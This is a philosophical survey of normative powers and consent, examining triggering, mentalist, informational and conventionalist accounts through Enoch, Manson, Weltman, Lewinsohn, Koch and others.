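Chang thinks that explanations based on values or principles miss the most interesting feature of normative powers, that they seem to make our reasons "up to us". Suppose one principle gives you a reason to wash someone's car if you promise to, and another gives you a reason to make amends if you punch someone on the nose. You choose whether to promise and what to promise, just as you choose whether to punch someone and whom to punch. Promising widens the range of things you can have reason to do, but so does having a child. In every case, you do something and a principle you did not choose determines what reasons you then have.

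Chang argues that it makes no difference if the explanation appeals to a value instead. The value of autonomy may give people a reason to avoid slavery, but that reason is not up to them. She makes this criticism of Hurd and Shiffrin as well as Raz. In the online discussion she extended it to Tadros, since a reason to keep off a grave is not up to us either.

Chang locates the power in the will itself. Someone who uses what she calls a robust normative power makes something a reason by willing it to be one. She compares this to stipulating that a made-up word, "vallume", means beautiful light that is hidden. The word means this because the speaker gave it that meaning, and a speaker who later uses it differently makes a mistake. Being ten pounds overweight may already give someone a reason to avoid sugar, because health is valuable or because they want to be healthy. In the same way that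 the speaker gives the word a meaning, they can make that fact an additional reason by committing to treat it as one.

Chang adds that people can do this only when they cannot measure the competing considerations in units on a single scale. If they can, how the reasons compare is already fully determined, which leaves no room for the will. On the usual view, rational agents only recognise reasons and respond to them. She objects that this leaves people so little to do that an AI system with enough training examples might qualify as a rational agent.

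This account is hard to apply to consent. Someone who commits to becoming a philosopher rather than an architect gives a reason to themselves, but an owner who lends a car changes what another person may do. A passer-by can will just as firmly that the traveller be free to take the car, but this doesn't give the traveller permission, because the passer-by has no authority over the car and can't get it by willing. The condition about measurement doesn't seem to fit either, since a creditor can release a debtor even if only money is at stake. Chang suggests only that consent may be a genuine power insofar as it involves this kind of willing, and doubted in the online discussion that even promising typically does.

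Tadros replied that "up to us" can mean two things. Suppose a patient will die without an operation and owes it to her children to stay alive. She has a duty to consent, so she is not morally free to refuse. Yet the surgeon may operate only if she says yes, so the surgeon's permission is still up to her. Tadros thinks a theory of normative powers has to explain how she can change the surgeon's duty directly, and that this ability involves no special kind of freedom. He also points out that a deeper explanation of why her act changes the duty would not show that something else had changed it.

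This is a good reply. Unlike a punch, the patient's "yes" works only as an act of release. A theory that explains why such acts succeed therefore explains something distinctive about consent, even if patients have no more freedom over their reasons than people who throw punches.

### A power-holder who gains nothing

Interest-based theories can easily accommodate the custard case, because they justify having the power and not each use of it. They have more difficulty explaining why someone has the power when having it does him no good. Imagine a retired man who no longer drives his car. His relatives keep asking to borrow it. He hates arguments, so he always says yes and then worries until they bring it back. He enjoys neither helping them nor making the decision, and he would be happier if everyone knew that his "yes" had no effect. According to an authority-based theory, his "yes" still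 gives his relatives permission because the car is his, even though they may be taking advantage of him.

A theory that considered only this man's interests would imply that he lacks the power. Raz's late definition, taken literally, seems to imply the same. As Chang quotes it, the test is whether it is desirable, all things considered, that "that person" should be able to make the change. If the man lacked the power, his niece would wrong him by driving off after a clear "yes" just as if she had taken the car without asking, which is hard to believe. Raz could insist that having a say over one's own property is good for everyone, including people who hate having it, but this man may still lose more than he gains.

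Most people who explain these powers by people's interests would appeal to the benefits of a general rule. This gives the right verdict, but it explains the man's power over his own car by how such powers benefit other people. Chang adds that if a power's existence depends on whether people would use it well overall, we cannot tell in advance whether it exists.

The two families of theories diverge more sharply if everyone is like the retired man. Suppose all patients came to find medical decisions a burden, and would be healthier and happier if a wise official decided for them. An interest-based theory suggests that the official's permission could then replace the patient's, unless deciding for oneself is valuable enough to outweigh these gains. An authority-based theory implies that patients would first have to hand the decision over. The authority-based view is more plausible here, because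 an official who ordered an operation on an unwilling patient would seem to wrong the patient, however good the results.

Authority-based theories have more trouble with slavery. If being in charge of one's life includes deciding what others may do with it, it is unclear why people cannot consent to being enslaved. A defender might reply that nobody can use their standing to destroy it, but patients who refuse life-saving treatment do that, and few people think doctors may ignore them. An interest-based theory can explain the limit more simply, because people do not benefit from being able to become slaves.

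## Enoch: consent sets off reasons that were already there

Besides his account of autonomy, Enoch has a triggering explanation of how people give one another reasons by saying so. Their words change the facts, and a reason that already existed applies to the new facts. He developed this explanation mainly for requests, and Manson later extended it to consent.

### Three ways of giving a reason

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch (2011) imagines that he is about to tell a colleague exactly what he thinks of him. A friend points out that doing so will damage the department's intellectual atmosphere. The friend gives Enoch a reason to keep quiet, but only by showing him one he already had. Enoch calls this purely epistemic reason-giving.

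When a grocer raises the price of milk, her customers gain a reason to buy less of it. But they already had a reason to save money, and perhaps a conditional reason to buy less milk if the price went up. The new reason follows from the old one and the change in price. Enoch calls this triggering a reason. A pedestrian who steps into the road similarly gives a driver a reason to brake, because drivers already have a reason to stop for people who are crossing. Neither the grocer nor the pedestrian needs to intend to give anyone a reason.

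Requests seem different. In an example that also opens Enoch's *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), he is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't particularly interest a colleague, who has no reason to read it. When Enoch asks the colleague to take a look, the colleague gains a reason to do so. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving. If, instead of just asking, he had arranged for the university to deny tenure to unhelpful colleagues, that would be mere triggering.

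### The scope argument

Enoch argues that requests nevertheless work by triggering. Before he asks, the colleague has no reason to read the draft, and afterwards the colleague has one. It was therefore already true that if Enoch asked, the colleague would have a reason. It is tempting to conclude that the colleague had a conditional reason all along, but Enoch thinks this is too quick, because the "if" sentence has two readings:

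- Wide scope: the colleague has a reason to (read the draft if Enoch asks).
- Narrow scope: if Enoch asks, the colleague has a reason to read the draft.

If A stands for Enoch's asking, D for the colleague's reading the draft, and R for "the colleague has a reason to make it true that", the wide-scope reading is R(A → D) and the narrow-scope reading is A → R(D). On the wide-scope reading, the colleague has a reason before anyone asks. That reason is easy to satisfy, since a colleague who hides in the library so that Enoch can't ask does not act against it. On the narrow-scope reading, the colleague need not have a reason until Enoch asks. The fact that the colleague had no reason before and has one now supports only the narrow-scope reading.

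But we still need to know why the narrow-scope reading is true. If Enoch had said, "The draft I am working on is really cool!", that would have given the colleague no reason to read it, and a request from a complete stranger might not have given the colleague one either. The natural explanation is that the colleague already had a reason to read the draft if Enoch asked, but no reason to read it if Enoch praised it or if a stranger asked. The wide-scope reading would then explain the narrow-scope one, and the request would trigger a reason that already existed.

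Enoch then draws on the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who calls explanations of this kind the Standard Model. They explain why someone would have a reason or duty in certain circumstances by citing another reason or duty that the person has anyway. Schroeder contrasts this with the Constitutive Model. Suppose someone believes that all obligations come from God's commands. They can't explain this by a prior obligation to obey God, because that obligation would also have to come from a command. On the Constitutive Model, they can say instead that being under an obligation simply is being commanded by God.

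On the Constitutive Model, having a reason to read the draft would consist in Enoch's having asked. Enoch finds this impossible to believe. God's unique place in the universe gives divine command theory some plausibility, but nothing similar supports such a view of Enoch's requests. Requests also give reasons only sometimes, depending on who asks whom for what. Enoch therefore returns to the Standard Model.

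The legal philosopher John Gardner suggested to Enoch that this could be put as a practical syllogism, an argument from a general premise and a particular one to a conclusion about what to do. The general premise might be that one has a reason to read what colleagues ask one to read, and the particular premise that a colleague has asked one to read this draft. Someone who makes a request makes the particular premise true, while someone who gives a purely epistemic reason points out an argument whose premises were already true. On Enoch's view, nobody can make the general premise true just by asking.

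The argument assumes that there is no third kind of explanation. Schroeder offered this only as a conjecture, and Enoch says he has no proof of it but that neither he nor Schroeder can think of an alternative. Tadros, who defines a normative power as a power to alter rights and duties directly, might say that direct alteration is the alternative. He would then have to explain why Enoch's request succeeds where a stranger's fails, which is hard to do without mentioning something that was true before either person asked.

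*Second-personal Reason-giving* (Peter 2015) presents Enoch's argument as directed against the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If you accidentally step on someone's toe and they tell you to move, Darwall thinks their claim gives you a new reason, distinct from sympathy, which exists only because people are answerable to one another in such matters. Enoch objects that this seems to create reasons from nothing. Peter accepts that triggering explains some of these cases, perhaps including the toe, but not all of them. She thinks people's claims on one another matter in their own right when their other reasons leave it uncertain what they ought to do. Even if she is right, this would not cover ordinary consent, because the traveller already knows to leave the car alone before the owner speaks.

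### What separates a request from a rise in the price of milk

If requests trigger reasons, Enoch has to explain why they seem so different from price rises. His first answer is that nobody can make a request without intending to give the other person a reason, whereas the grocer can raise prices without intending this.

This intention isn't enough, as Enoch shows with an example from David Estlund. The son of a brutal dictator "orders" you to do something. He has no authority to give orders, even under his father's rules, but if you disobey, his father will be so angry that he will brutalise innocent people. The son has given you a reason to do as he says, and he intended to. But he has only triggered the reason you always had to prevent such disasters.

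Threats have the same feature. If a gangster says he will kill you unless you leave town, you have the same reason to leave as you would if a kind stranger warned you about him. The gangster's intention to give you a reason makes his remark a threat, but it adds nothing to the reason. If you treat the threat as a warning and leave, it has worked perfectly.

A request can fail even when the other person does what the speaker asked. Suppose the colleague doesn't care what Enoch wants, but reads the draft because the department chair overheard the request and would be annoyed by a refusal. Enoch gets his reader, but not in the way he intended. He wanted the colleague to read the draft because he had asked. He concludes that one person attempts to give another a reason robustly when three conditions hold:

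1. The speaker intends to give the addressee a reason to do something, and communicates this intention.
2. The speaker intends the addressee to recognise the intention.
3. The speaker intends the addressee's reason to depend on this recognition "in an appropriate way".

Enoch adds two conditions for success. First, the addressee must recognise the speaker's intentions and give them the right role in deciding what to do. If the colleague understands the request but disregards it, this condition fails, though the colleague may still have a reason to read the draft. The second condition is normative. The attempt must actually produce a reason, which requires that there already be a reason to do, roughly, what the speaker intends the addressee to have a reason to do. People have a general reason, within limits, to do what their colleagues ask, but nobody has a general reason to do what the dictator's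 child commands, so he fails this condition even if he has all three intentions.

### From giving a reason to ending a duty

Consent usually gives nobody a reason to act, as in the custard case, so Enoch's account has to change before it can explain consent. Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, changes it by considering how people withdraw commands. A colonel who orders an attack puts the soldiers under a duty to carry it out, and that duty ends when the colonel calls "Stop!" The colonel intends to end the duty by getting the soldiers to recognise that very intention. Manson thinks it would be odd if commands worked this way but their withdrawal did not, and he argues that consent has the same structure as withdrawing a command.

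Manson calls this robust reason-changing. In the case of the car, the owner intends to remove the traveller's reason for leaving the car alone, intends the traveller to recognise this, and intends the change to depend on that recognition. The owner also acts to fulfil these intentions, for example by handing over the keys. Manson requires an act of this kind instead of requiring, as Enoch does, that the speaker actually communicate the intention.

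For Manson, consent operates against a background of conditional norms. The traveller, for example, has a duty not to take the car unless the owner consents. In the terms of the scope argument, the condition is part of the duty, so the duty remains in force after the owner says yes. Consent ends the simpler duty not to take the car, which followed from the conditional duty for as long as the owner had not agreed. On this view, consent leaves people's basic duties unchanged, just as a rise in the price of milk leaves their reason to save money unchanged.

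If a normative power must alter duties directly, as Tadros says, perhaps the owner does not exercise one in this case. But the owner still ends the simpler duty by an act of release, which nobody does by moving house.

Manson's account also explains why consent has no fixed form. A pedestrian has to step into the road to give the driver a reason to brake, because the reason comes from the danger, but an owner can release the traveller with a nod, a note or a wave towards the keys. Manson compares this to a colonel ordering an attack by saying "The sun is out in Florida", a code phrase chosen to deceive enemy spies. The words themselves don't matter as long as the soldiers can recognise what the colonel intends by them.

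Enoch's distinction between the two success conditions also applies to a surgeon who asks for permission only from fear of prison. In the surgeon's thinking, the patient's "yes" doesn't play the role the patient intends. But it still meets the condition in the surgeon's duty, so the surgeon may operate.

### Can consent take place entirely in the mind?

Hurd and Alexander think that a mental act is enough to remove the duty, a view Manson calls mentalism. On this view, what people say or do only lets others know about the act. Alexander describes the act as mentally waiving one's right to object. Hurd argues that a severely disabled person who has no means of communicating can still consent, although nobody will ever find out.

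Mentalists also point out that private decisions can change what others may do. Suppose you have left a bag at an airport and decide you can't be bothered to go back for it. Someone who takes it after that doesn't wrong you, even though you have told nobody. Manson replies that abandoning a bag gives up a right in general, whereas consent permits particular people to do particular things.

Manson tests mentalism with a woman who wants a suitor to kiss her hand and has decided not to object. She then notices a wealthier suitor watching. To keep the wealthier man interested, she tells the first suitor, "No, you may not", planning to explain later. The first suitor kisses her hand anyway. Mentalists have to say he doesn't wrong her, because she had already consented in her mind, although he is to blame for ignoring what she said. Manson thinks the suitor does wrong her, because her refusal should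 have settled the matter.

Such cases won't persuade a committed mentalist, so Manson relies mainly on the intentions involved in consent. In consenting, the owner intends the traveller to recognise the act as consent. An owner who does nothing the traveller could recognise can't be carrying out that intention. The owner may have decided to lend the car, but deciding to consent isn't consenting, just as deciding to give an order isn't giving one.

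This argument works only if consent resembles commands in the relevant way. Manson allows that some private changes of mind affect what wrongs us. A remark that would have wronged you by offending your religious convictions may not wrong you once you have lost them. He says this is a change in the facts, not the use of a power. A mentalist could say the same of private consent, but would then have to explain why consent works so differently from promises and commands. The mentalist could instead appeal to silent forgiveness, since Chang thinks normative powers don't need communication to create reasons. If she is right, Manson can't assume that every power requires an act aimed at someone else.

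Consent seems closer to a command than to private forgiveness because it settles how someone else may treat you. Manson imagines a surgeon who receives a signed consent form and says, "Thank you for that, I shall take that information into account". The reply is absurd because the surgeon treats the signature as evidence when the patient was using it to decide the matter. A mentalist could say the patient had already decided privately. But Owens's example of Kate suggests that a person can be known to want someone's company and still not have invited them.

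Manson's theory has trouble with another of his own cases. A woman buys a vintage motorcycle that she believes doesn't work. To please her boss, she tells him to come and take it for a ride, planning to look surprised when it won't start. It starts, and he rides it. Manson thinks, plausibly, that the boss has her permission. But Manson also describes her as wanting her boss to believe falsely that she intends to change what he may do. If she has no such intention, she doesn't meet the first condition of Manson's account. He could say that she does intend to permit the ride but expects the permission to be useless. Otherwise he would have to accept that consent depends on the intention a person openly expresses, even if they don't have it.

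An unread note is a harder case for Manson. If the woman leaves a note saying a friend may borrow the motorcycle, and the friend takes the motorcycle without seeing the note, Manson thinks the friend is to blame but doesn't wrong her. This is almost exactly what mentalists say about the suitor. They can reasonably ask why an unread note should end the friend's duty if a firm decision doesn't. Manson answers that leaving the note was an act aimed at the friend's recognition. That distinguishes it from a decision, but it's less clear why the aim should matter to the friend's duty when the friend knows nothing about it.

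### Do requests only supply information?

Mentalists treat consenting behaviour as a report of something that has already happened. *What Makes Requests Normative?* (Weltman 2023) defends a similar view of requests. If you ask for the salt, your neighbour learns that you want it. Your wanting it was already a reason to pass it, and your neighbour would have had the same reason if they had learned what you wanted some other way. On this view, all requests give reasons in the same way as the friend's warning to Enoch against making a scene.

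Weltman uses the view to explain insincere requests. Suppose someone pays you five dollars to ask Val for a book you don't want. If Val saw the payment, your request gives her no reason to hand it over. If she didn't, she reasonably believes you want the book and acts sensibly in passing it to you. On Enoch's account, your request may give her no reason, because you may lack the necessary intentions. Weltman thinks this result is wrong, and compares insincere promises, which still bind the people who make them.

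Enoch can agree that Val acts sensibly, because her belief that she has a reason is justified, though false. Weltman himself says the request doesn't change what she has reason to do given all the facts. The comparison with promises gives Weltman little support, since an insincere promise creates a real duty, not just the appearance of one.

Lewis (2018) gives a harder case for the informational view in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*. Sioned is running for election and wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign, although this would seriously disrupt Ffion's work and family life. Ffion knows what Sioned wants, and Sioned knows that she knows, but Sioned is too proud to ask. Eventually she asks. Lewis thinks that the request gives Ffion a new reason, although Ffion learns nothing new from it about what Sioned wants.

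Weltman answers such cases by saying that requests almost always reveal something more than wishes do. Sioned's request might show, for instance, that her wish is strong enough to overcome her pride. To remove these differences, he imagines telling guests at a party that his wishes and requests will express the same desires that evening. He then *requests* the carrot on a guest's left and *wishes* for the one on the right, but the guest has time to pass only one. Weltman thinks the guest should pass the right-hand carrot if it is slightly easier to reach, so the request has no extra force. He admits that he has no further argument for this verdict. Even someone who accepts it might suspect that the announcement has turned the wish into another way of asking.

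In *How Requests Create Reasons*, Mossé objects that the informational view misses what requests are for. You ought to help strangers sometimes, but you needn't help every stranger who looks lost in the subway. You can keep telling yourself that you will help the next one, and so end up helping nobody. But if a lost stranger asks you for directions, you need a reason to refuse this time. If the request only reminded you of your general duty, you would be as free to put off helping as you were before.

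Weltman doesn't extend his informational view of requests to consent. He considers a diner who plans to ask a friend to stop them ordering french fries. The friend shouldn't interfere before the diner asks, however well the friend knows what the diner wants. Weltman explains that the request also gives consent, which changes what the friend may do. If the diner had consented a week before making the request, the request would have added only information. Likewise, when a patient asks a helper to cut out a splinter, the helper may learn from the request what the patient wants, but the consent it contains also changes what the helper may do. Weltman's defence of the informational view depends on this difference between requests and consent.

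### Monti's objections

Monti (2021) argues in *Against triggering accounts of robust reason-giving* that Enoch's account is overinclusive, cannot adequately distinguish robust reason-giving from threats, and cannot adequately explain why nobody can robustly give reasons for belief. Each objection bears on what Enoch means by "an appropriate way".

Enoch's account might include too much. Suppose a donor will pay for a hospital ward if you do something because you recognise that your neighbour intends to give you a reason to do it. The neighbour knows this and tells you to stand on one leg. The neighbour has all three of Enoch's intentions, and you now have a good reason to stand on one leg. But the neighbour seems only to have taken advantage of the donor's offer, much as the dictator's child takes advantage of his father's temper.

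Enoch can say that your reason depends on the neighbour's intention in the wrong way, because it comes from the value of the ward. But on his account, the reason to read a colleague's draft also comes from some prior reason. He therefore has to say which prior reasons are of the right kind, and the three intentions don't settle that. Such cases threaten consent less, because consent releases the addressee from a duty owed to the person who consents. The donor could give a surgeon a strong reason to operate on an unwilling patient, but the surgeon would still owe the patient a duty not to operate.

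Changing the gangster example shows the difficulty about threats. Suppose the gangster kills only people who understood his demand and refused it. Your reason to leave town now does depend on your recognising his intention, as he meant it to. Enoch could reply that the gangster, unlike someone making a request, doesn't care whether you treat his wishes as mattering in themselves, so long as you go. Enoch could therefore require the speaker to intend that the addressee treat the request itself as a reason, and not merely as a sign or cause of something else that matters.

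This gives the right result about the gangster. It also brings Enoch closer to Monti, who suggests that people give reasons robustly by giving them directly, with nothing in between to explain them. Enoch would still insist that a standing reason explains why the addressee is right to treat the request as a reason, and the case of the dictator's child shows why Enoch needs this claim. The child may want you to obey simply because he said so, but his wanting this doesn't make his saying so a reason.

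Reasons for belief raise a different problem. If a reliable friend tells you that the last train has gone, you have a reason to believe it, because her word is evidence. She can give you a reason to lend her an umbrella just by asking, but she can't give you a reason to believe something that way. Yet you may well have a conditional reason to believe what reliable friends intend you to believe, and it isn't obvious why she can't trigger that reason robustly. Enoch could answer that this is only a reason to follow the evidence, so her intention is irrelevant, as the gangster's is. That seems right, but the answer again depends on the kind of reason she triggers. Consent has a similar limit. A friend can permit you to read her diary, but she can't permit you to conclude from it that she was happy, because whether you should conclude that depends on what the diary says.

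### Why was there a conditional reason?

Enoch explains how requests and consent work if the right conditional reasons exist, but not why those reasons exist. Lewis makes this complaint about requests. A command triggers a reason to obey, and the speaker's authority explains why that reason exists. Parents may have authority because they are responsible for their children, and employers because of a contract. Sioned has no authority over Ffion, so something else must explain why Ffion has a reason to help if Sioned asks.

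Lewis answers that Ffion values Sioned in a way that is up to her, as people do when they feel affection or admiration for someone. Mossé appeals instead to duties that leave people free to choose when and whom to help. In Mossé's view, a request creates a reason when treating it as a reason would help the addressee fulfil such a duty and let the speaker decide whether to depend on the addressee's help. This explains why nobody can create a reason for murder by requesting it, since people have no duty of this kind to commit murder.

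Neither answer applies to consent. A patient can release a surgeon from the duty not to cut them open even if the surgeon feels no affection or admiration for them. That duty also doesn't let the surgeon choose which patients to spare, whereas the duty to help strangers lets people choose whom to help. The conditional duty behind consent therefore needs its own explanation, which might come from the desirability Raz appeals to, from Owens's permissive interests or from each person's authority over a domain. Enoch suggests that Raz's theory of authority is best seen as an account of which conditional reasons exist.

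Consent may also fit the Constitutive Model better than requests do. It's absurd to say that having a reason to read a draft consists in Enoch's having asked, but less absurd to say that wronging someone consists in using what is theirs for a purpose they haven't agreed to, which is close to Ripstein's view. Consent would then remove the wrong because of what wronging people is, and no more basic duty would be needed to explain why. But, as Valentini objected to Ripstein, we would still need an account of what belongs to whom.

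Enoch and Manson can explain how the owner meets the condition in the traveller's duty. They need another theory to explain why the owner can meet it but a passer-by who says the same words, with all the intentions Manson requires, cannot.

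## Whether the power can exist without social rules

Conventionalists can easily explain why an owner can release the traveller and a passer-by cannot. They can say that the owner's society accepts a rule that lets a car's owner, but not a passer-by, lend it by saying "yes". But this explanation doesn't cover people who share no rules. Suppose Nadia and Joel meet in a desert. They come from peoples who have never had contact and who share no language or customs. Nadia sees that Joel is thirsty and holds out her flask, meaning that he may drink.

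Social rules might matter in two ways. Without them, Nadia might be unable to give permission at all, or Joel might not wrong her by drinking uninvited, in which case there would be no wrong for her permission to remove.

### Hume, Rawls and Hart

Hume distinguished the same two claims about promises. According to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, the first is that a promise would be unintelligible before people had set up a convention of promising, and the second is that even an intelligible promise would create no obligation without that convention. According to Cohon (2006), Hume was attacking the view that keeping promises is a natural virtue.

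To defend the claim about intelligibility, Hume asked what happens in the mind of someone who sincerely says "I promise". He ruled out a resolution to do the thing promised, because people can resolve to do something without being bound to do it. He concluded that the speaker would have to will the obligation itself, and he thought this impossible. In his view, obligations depend on feelings of approval and disapproval, and nobody can change those feelings at will.

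Hume added in a footnote that philosophers who base morality on reason face a worse problem. They think obligations consist in relations between things, but an act of will changes nothing else in the universe. They might reply that the act of will is itself a new thing that creates the obligation. Hume objected that someone who wills an obligation would then be willing only their own act of will. Unlike his objection about feelings, this one doesn't depend on his own theory of morality.

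Rawls, in a 1955 paper, and Hart, in *The Concept of Law*, both held that promising requires an accepted rule. Rawls compared promising to a move in a game. Anyone can run across a field and slide into a bag, but nobody can steal a base unless the game of baseball exists. Similarly, saying "I promise" makes a promise only where there is a practice of promising. If consent works the same way, an owner who slides the keys across the table lends the car only because an accepted rule counts that as lending.

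The baseball comparison illustrates the view more than it supports it. Threatening someone requires no accepted rule, and it isn't obvious that letting someone drink is more like stealing a base than making a threat. Lewinsohn adds that neither Rawls nor Hart gave a general account of which social rules are rules of promising. His own account extends Raz's test for legal powers to social rules in general.

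### Lewinsohn's argument

Lewinsohn also gives an argument that the act is impossible without such rules. It concerns what rational people who know the relevant facts can aim to do. In his main example, someone kicks a rock in order to take on an obligation. The argument has four premises:

1. A person can do X in order to bring about Y only if they think that doing X might help account for Y. Nobody who knows that arm movements don't affect the weather can raise an arm in order to make it rain tomorrow.
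2. Doing something does not help account for doing it in a more specific way. If Professor Plum kills Mr Boddy with a dagger, the fact that he killed him doesn't even partly explain the fact that he killed him with a dagger.
3. If one fact fully and directly explains a result, and nothing else would have produced it, other facts can help explain the result only by helping to explain that fact. When someone makes an omelette for breakfast, breaking the eggs helps explain why they cooked something only because it helps explain why they cooked an omelette.
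4. Kicking a rock in order to take on an obligation is a more specific way of kicking a rock.

Suppose that people take on an obligation whenever they act with the aim of taking it on by that very act. Lewinsohn calls this the Aim Principle. It implies that the kicker's obligation comes from kicking the rock with that aim. The kick could therefore help explain the obligation only by helping to explain why the kicker kicked with that aim, which it doesn't do. A kicker who understands the principle knows that the kick contributes nothing to explaining the obligation, and so can't kick the rock in order to take on the obligation by kicking it.

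The conclusion is easier to accept in another of Lewinsohn's examples. An ascetic worries that she may be wrong about what pleases God, but takes comfort in believing that God is pleased by anything people do in order to please him. On this view, squeezing a doorknob in order to please God would please him, and she can squeeze one whenever she likes. Yet it would be absurd for her to do this without some other reason to think that it might please him.

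### Can Nadia permit Joel to drink?

If Nadia and Joel shared a custom that people may drink from any flask held out to them, she could hold hers out in order to permit him to drink, because the gesture would help explain the permission. But they have no such custom. Suppose the only relevant principle is that people permit something by acting in order to permit it. Then Joel would have permission because Nadia held out the flask with that aim, and the gesture doesn't help explain why she has the aim. If she understands this, she can't hold out the flask in order to permit him to drink.

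Raz and Owens would say that Nadia permits Joel to drink by communicating an intention to permit it. So when she holds out the flask, she has to get Joel to believe that she is trying to give him permission by doing so. He can believe this only if he thinks she expects the gesture to work. If they are both rational and informed, he knows that she doesn't expect this, and she knows that he knows. Lewinsohn compares her to someone who announces that they can become invisible. Listeners who think the speaker is sane will understand the words but assume it is a joke.

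Chang's account of normative powers suggests that Nadia could simply will that Joel be free to drink, but Lewinsohn doubts that there is any such act. Most philosophers now deny that when people raise an arm, a separate act of willing comes between the intention and the movement. Some identify willing the movement with moving the arm, but Nadia's willing can't be the same thing as Joel's gaining permission if it is supposed to explain why he gains it. Replacing "willing" with "deciding" doesn't help much, since people who decide today to lend a car next week haven't lent it yet. Lewinsohn therefore thinks that such theories are best restated in terms of aims, which brings back the problem about the rock.

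Nadia can still show Joel that she is happy for him to drink her water. If he has a duty not to take it against her wishes, he can then drink without wronging her. Lewinsohn's argument doesn't apply to this case, because Nadia's gesture reveals a wish she already has. But she has then informed Joel of her wishes instead of releasing him by her say-so. Owens's host shows why the difference matters, because he permits guests to come although he hopes they will stay away.

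### Real and apparent intentions

The law seems to provide a counterexample to Lewinsohn, since many legal acts, such as signing a contract, appear to require an intention to change legal relations. He replies that the law generally looks for apparent intention, which is the intention that a reasonable person in the other party's position would attribute to the signer. Signing a document with an apparent intention consists of signing it in circumstances that give the other party reason to attribute that intention, and isn't just a more specific way of signing it. The signature therefore contributes something of its own, and people can sign in order to make a contract.

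A defender of natural powers could adopt the same solution. Perhaps Joel may drink if Nadia's gesture gives him good reason to think she intends to permit it. Lewinsohn answers that the usual reasons for relying on appearances come from institutions. Courts can't easily check what people were thinking, and trade would suffer if buyers had to find out. But even where there are no courts, Joel and Bolinger's surgeon both need to rely on signs, because Joel can't see what Nadia intends and the surgeon can't see whether a patient really wants an operation.

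This seems the most promising way around Lewinsohn's argument. It still requires a gesture that can reveal the right intention without a custom, and Lewinsohn leaves open whether any such gesture exists. A thirsty man who sees a stranger tilt her flask towards his mouth has good reason to think she wants him to drink, but less reason to think she is trying to change his duties.

### Koch's commentary

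In *Normative powers without conventions*, Koch (2024) challenges the premises about aims and explanation. People pour a glass of water in order to quench their thirst, even though pouring it helps only if they later intend to drink it. Koch asks why people who can rely on their future intentions can't also rely on their present ones. Nadia would then need to believe only that holding out the flask with the aim of giving Joel permission might do so.

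Koch also doubts that doing something never helps explain doing it in a more specific way. Someone who knows that a slide is fast can go down it in order to go down fast. Similarly, Nadia may want to release Joel before she considers how to do it. If she knows that any gesture she makes now will serve this aim, making the gesture might help explain why she makes it with that aim.

Lewinsohn replies to the point about present intentions with an example from *The Matrix*. Someone swallows a red pill to learn the truth, knowing that a blue pill would preserve an illusion. Lewinsohn thinks any principled reason for loosening his condition as Koch proposes would also allow us to say that this person swallowed a pill of any colour to learn the truth, which is false. Koch answers that a person must meet several conditions to act with an aim, and that conditions other than the loosened one can rule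 out that description.

The ascetic is a harder case for Koch. Like Nadia, the ascetic has her aim before she chooses an act, and she knows that whatever she does now will serve it. If this is enough for Nadia, the ascetic should also be able to please God by squeezing a doorknob. Koch could accept this conclusion, since it is absurd partly because it is hard to believe that God is so easily pleased. But anyone who shares Lewinsohn's judgement about the ascetic has a reason to keep his stricter premises.

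A further proposal accepts all the premises but changes what Nadia communicates. The intention she conveys would be to give permission by holding out the flask with the aim of conveying that very intention. She would no longer have to believe that the gesture alone contributes anything. Lewinsohn objects that, on the corresponding account of promising, a promise would be effective only if others knew that the person making it held the correct theory of why promises bind. That requirement is far too demanding, both for people in a desert and for anyone lending a car.

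Koch's best objection is that social acceptance isn't what makes a rule usable. If Lewinsohn's argument works, people can't use the Aim Principle even in a society where everyone accepts it. A rule is usable if it gives effect to something other than the aim of using it, such as a signature or a gesture. But a moral rule could do this whether or not anyone accepted it, and Koch sees no reason why such a rule would have to be social.

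Koch's objection succeeds against the claim that only social rules could give people the power to consent, but it is weaker against the claim that social rules actually do. It would be strange if morality contained a rule, unknown to everyone, that sliding keys across a table counts as lending a car. The words and gestures people use to give permission vary a great deal, and local custom is the obvious explanation for why a particular one works. The objection is more plausible for a general rule, such as that people may take what someone openly offers them.

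Another view is that customs only enable people to form the right intention, and that the intention then creates the obligation or permission. Lewinsohn objects that a rational person could then succeed only by misunderstanding why the act worked. If Nadia knew that the custom mattered only because it let her act with the aim of permitting, she would be in the same position as the person kicking the rock.

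### Powers before institutions

Laitinen defends the view that normative powers can exist without institutions by imagining two tired strangers in a desert, where no institution reaches them. One offers to fetch water for both, and the other accepts. The volunteer returns without the second stranger's share, and by then the second stranger may be too weak to go. The volunteer would have had some reason to bring the water even without promising, but Laitinen thinks the promise added another.

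MacCormick could explain this case without a normative power. The stranger who stayed behind would otherwise have fetched the water, so the volunteer's duty may come from having led that stranger to rely on the offer. The strangers also seem to understand offers and acceptances, and may have learned to do so in societies with rules about promising. The case of Nadia and Joel is a stricter test because they have no shared rules.

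Laitinen also argues that some powers must come before institutions because people created the institutions. If every power came from an earlier institution, the first one could never have begun. This shows that the general ability to set up rules must come before institutions. But people might have set up the first rules by gradually coming to follow the same customs, without anyone changing another person's duties by saying so. The argument therefore doesn't establish that people could consent before they had rules.

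Another challenge is that normative powers conflict with supervenience, the principle that two worlds can't differ in what people ought to do unless they also differ in some descriptive fact. Powers would break this principle if people could change duties without changing anything else. Laitinen replies that the descriptive facts include the past and the people who use the powers. Two neighbours may have identical flowers in front of them, but only one has promised to water them. Making a promise also changes the speaker's brain and moves the air. This reply removes the conflict, but a conventionalist can accept it too.

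### Hurtig: does consent change what people ought to do?

A different doubt applies even if people can perform the act. Hurtig (2020), in *Consent and Normativity*, argues that valid consent never changes what someone ought to do overall. He imagines a client who agrees to a large facial tattoo. The tattoo will be expensive, very painful, ugly and permanent. It will upset the client's friends and family, and the client will enjoy it only briefly. The tattooist will make a little money.

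Hurtig thinks the client's consent to the tattoo can't be valid. If the client doesn't realise that the reasons against the tattoo are decisive, the client doesn't know enough to consent. If the client does realise this and agrees anyway, the client is weak-willed and so not competent. Hurtig concludes that people can validly consent only to what there was already most reason to do, and that their consent then makes no difference. He calls this "the application problem".

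Hurtig argues that refusals have no force of their own either. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a life-saving transfusion in the belief that God forbids it. If God forbids it, that is the reason not to give the transfusion, and the refusal adds nothing. If God doesn't, the belief is false, and Hurtig denies that a false belief can supply a reason. He also rejects the idea that the refusal creates a decisive reason by itself, because that would create a reason from nothing.

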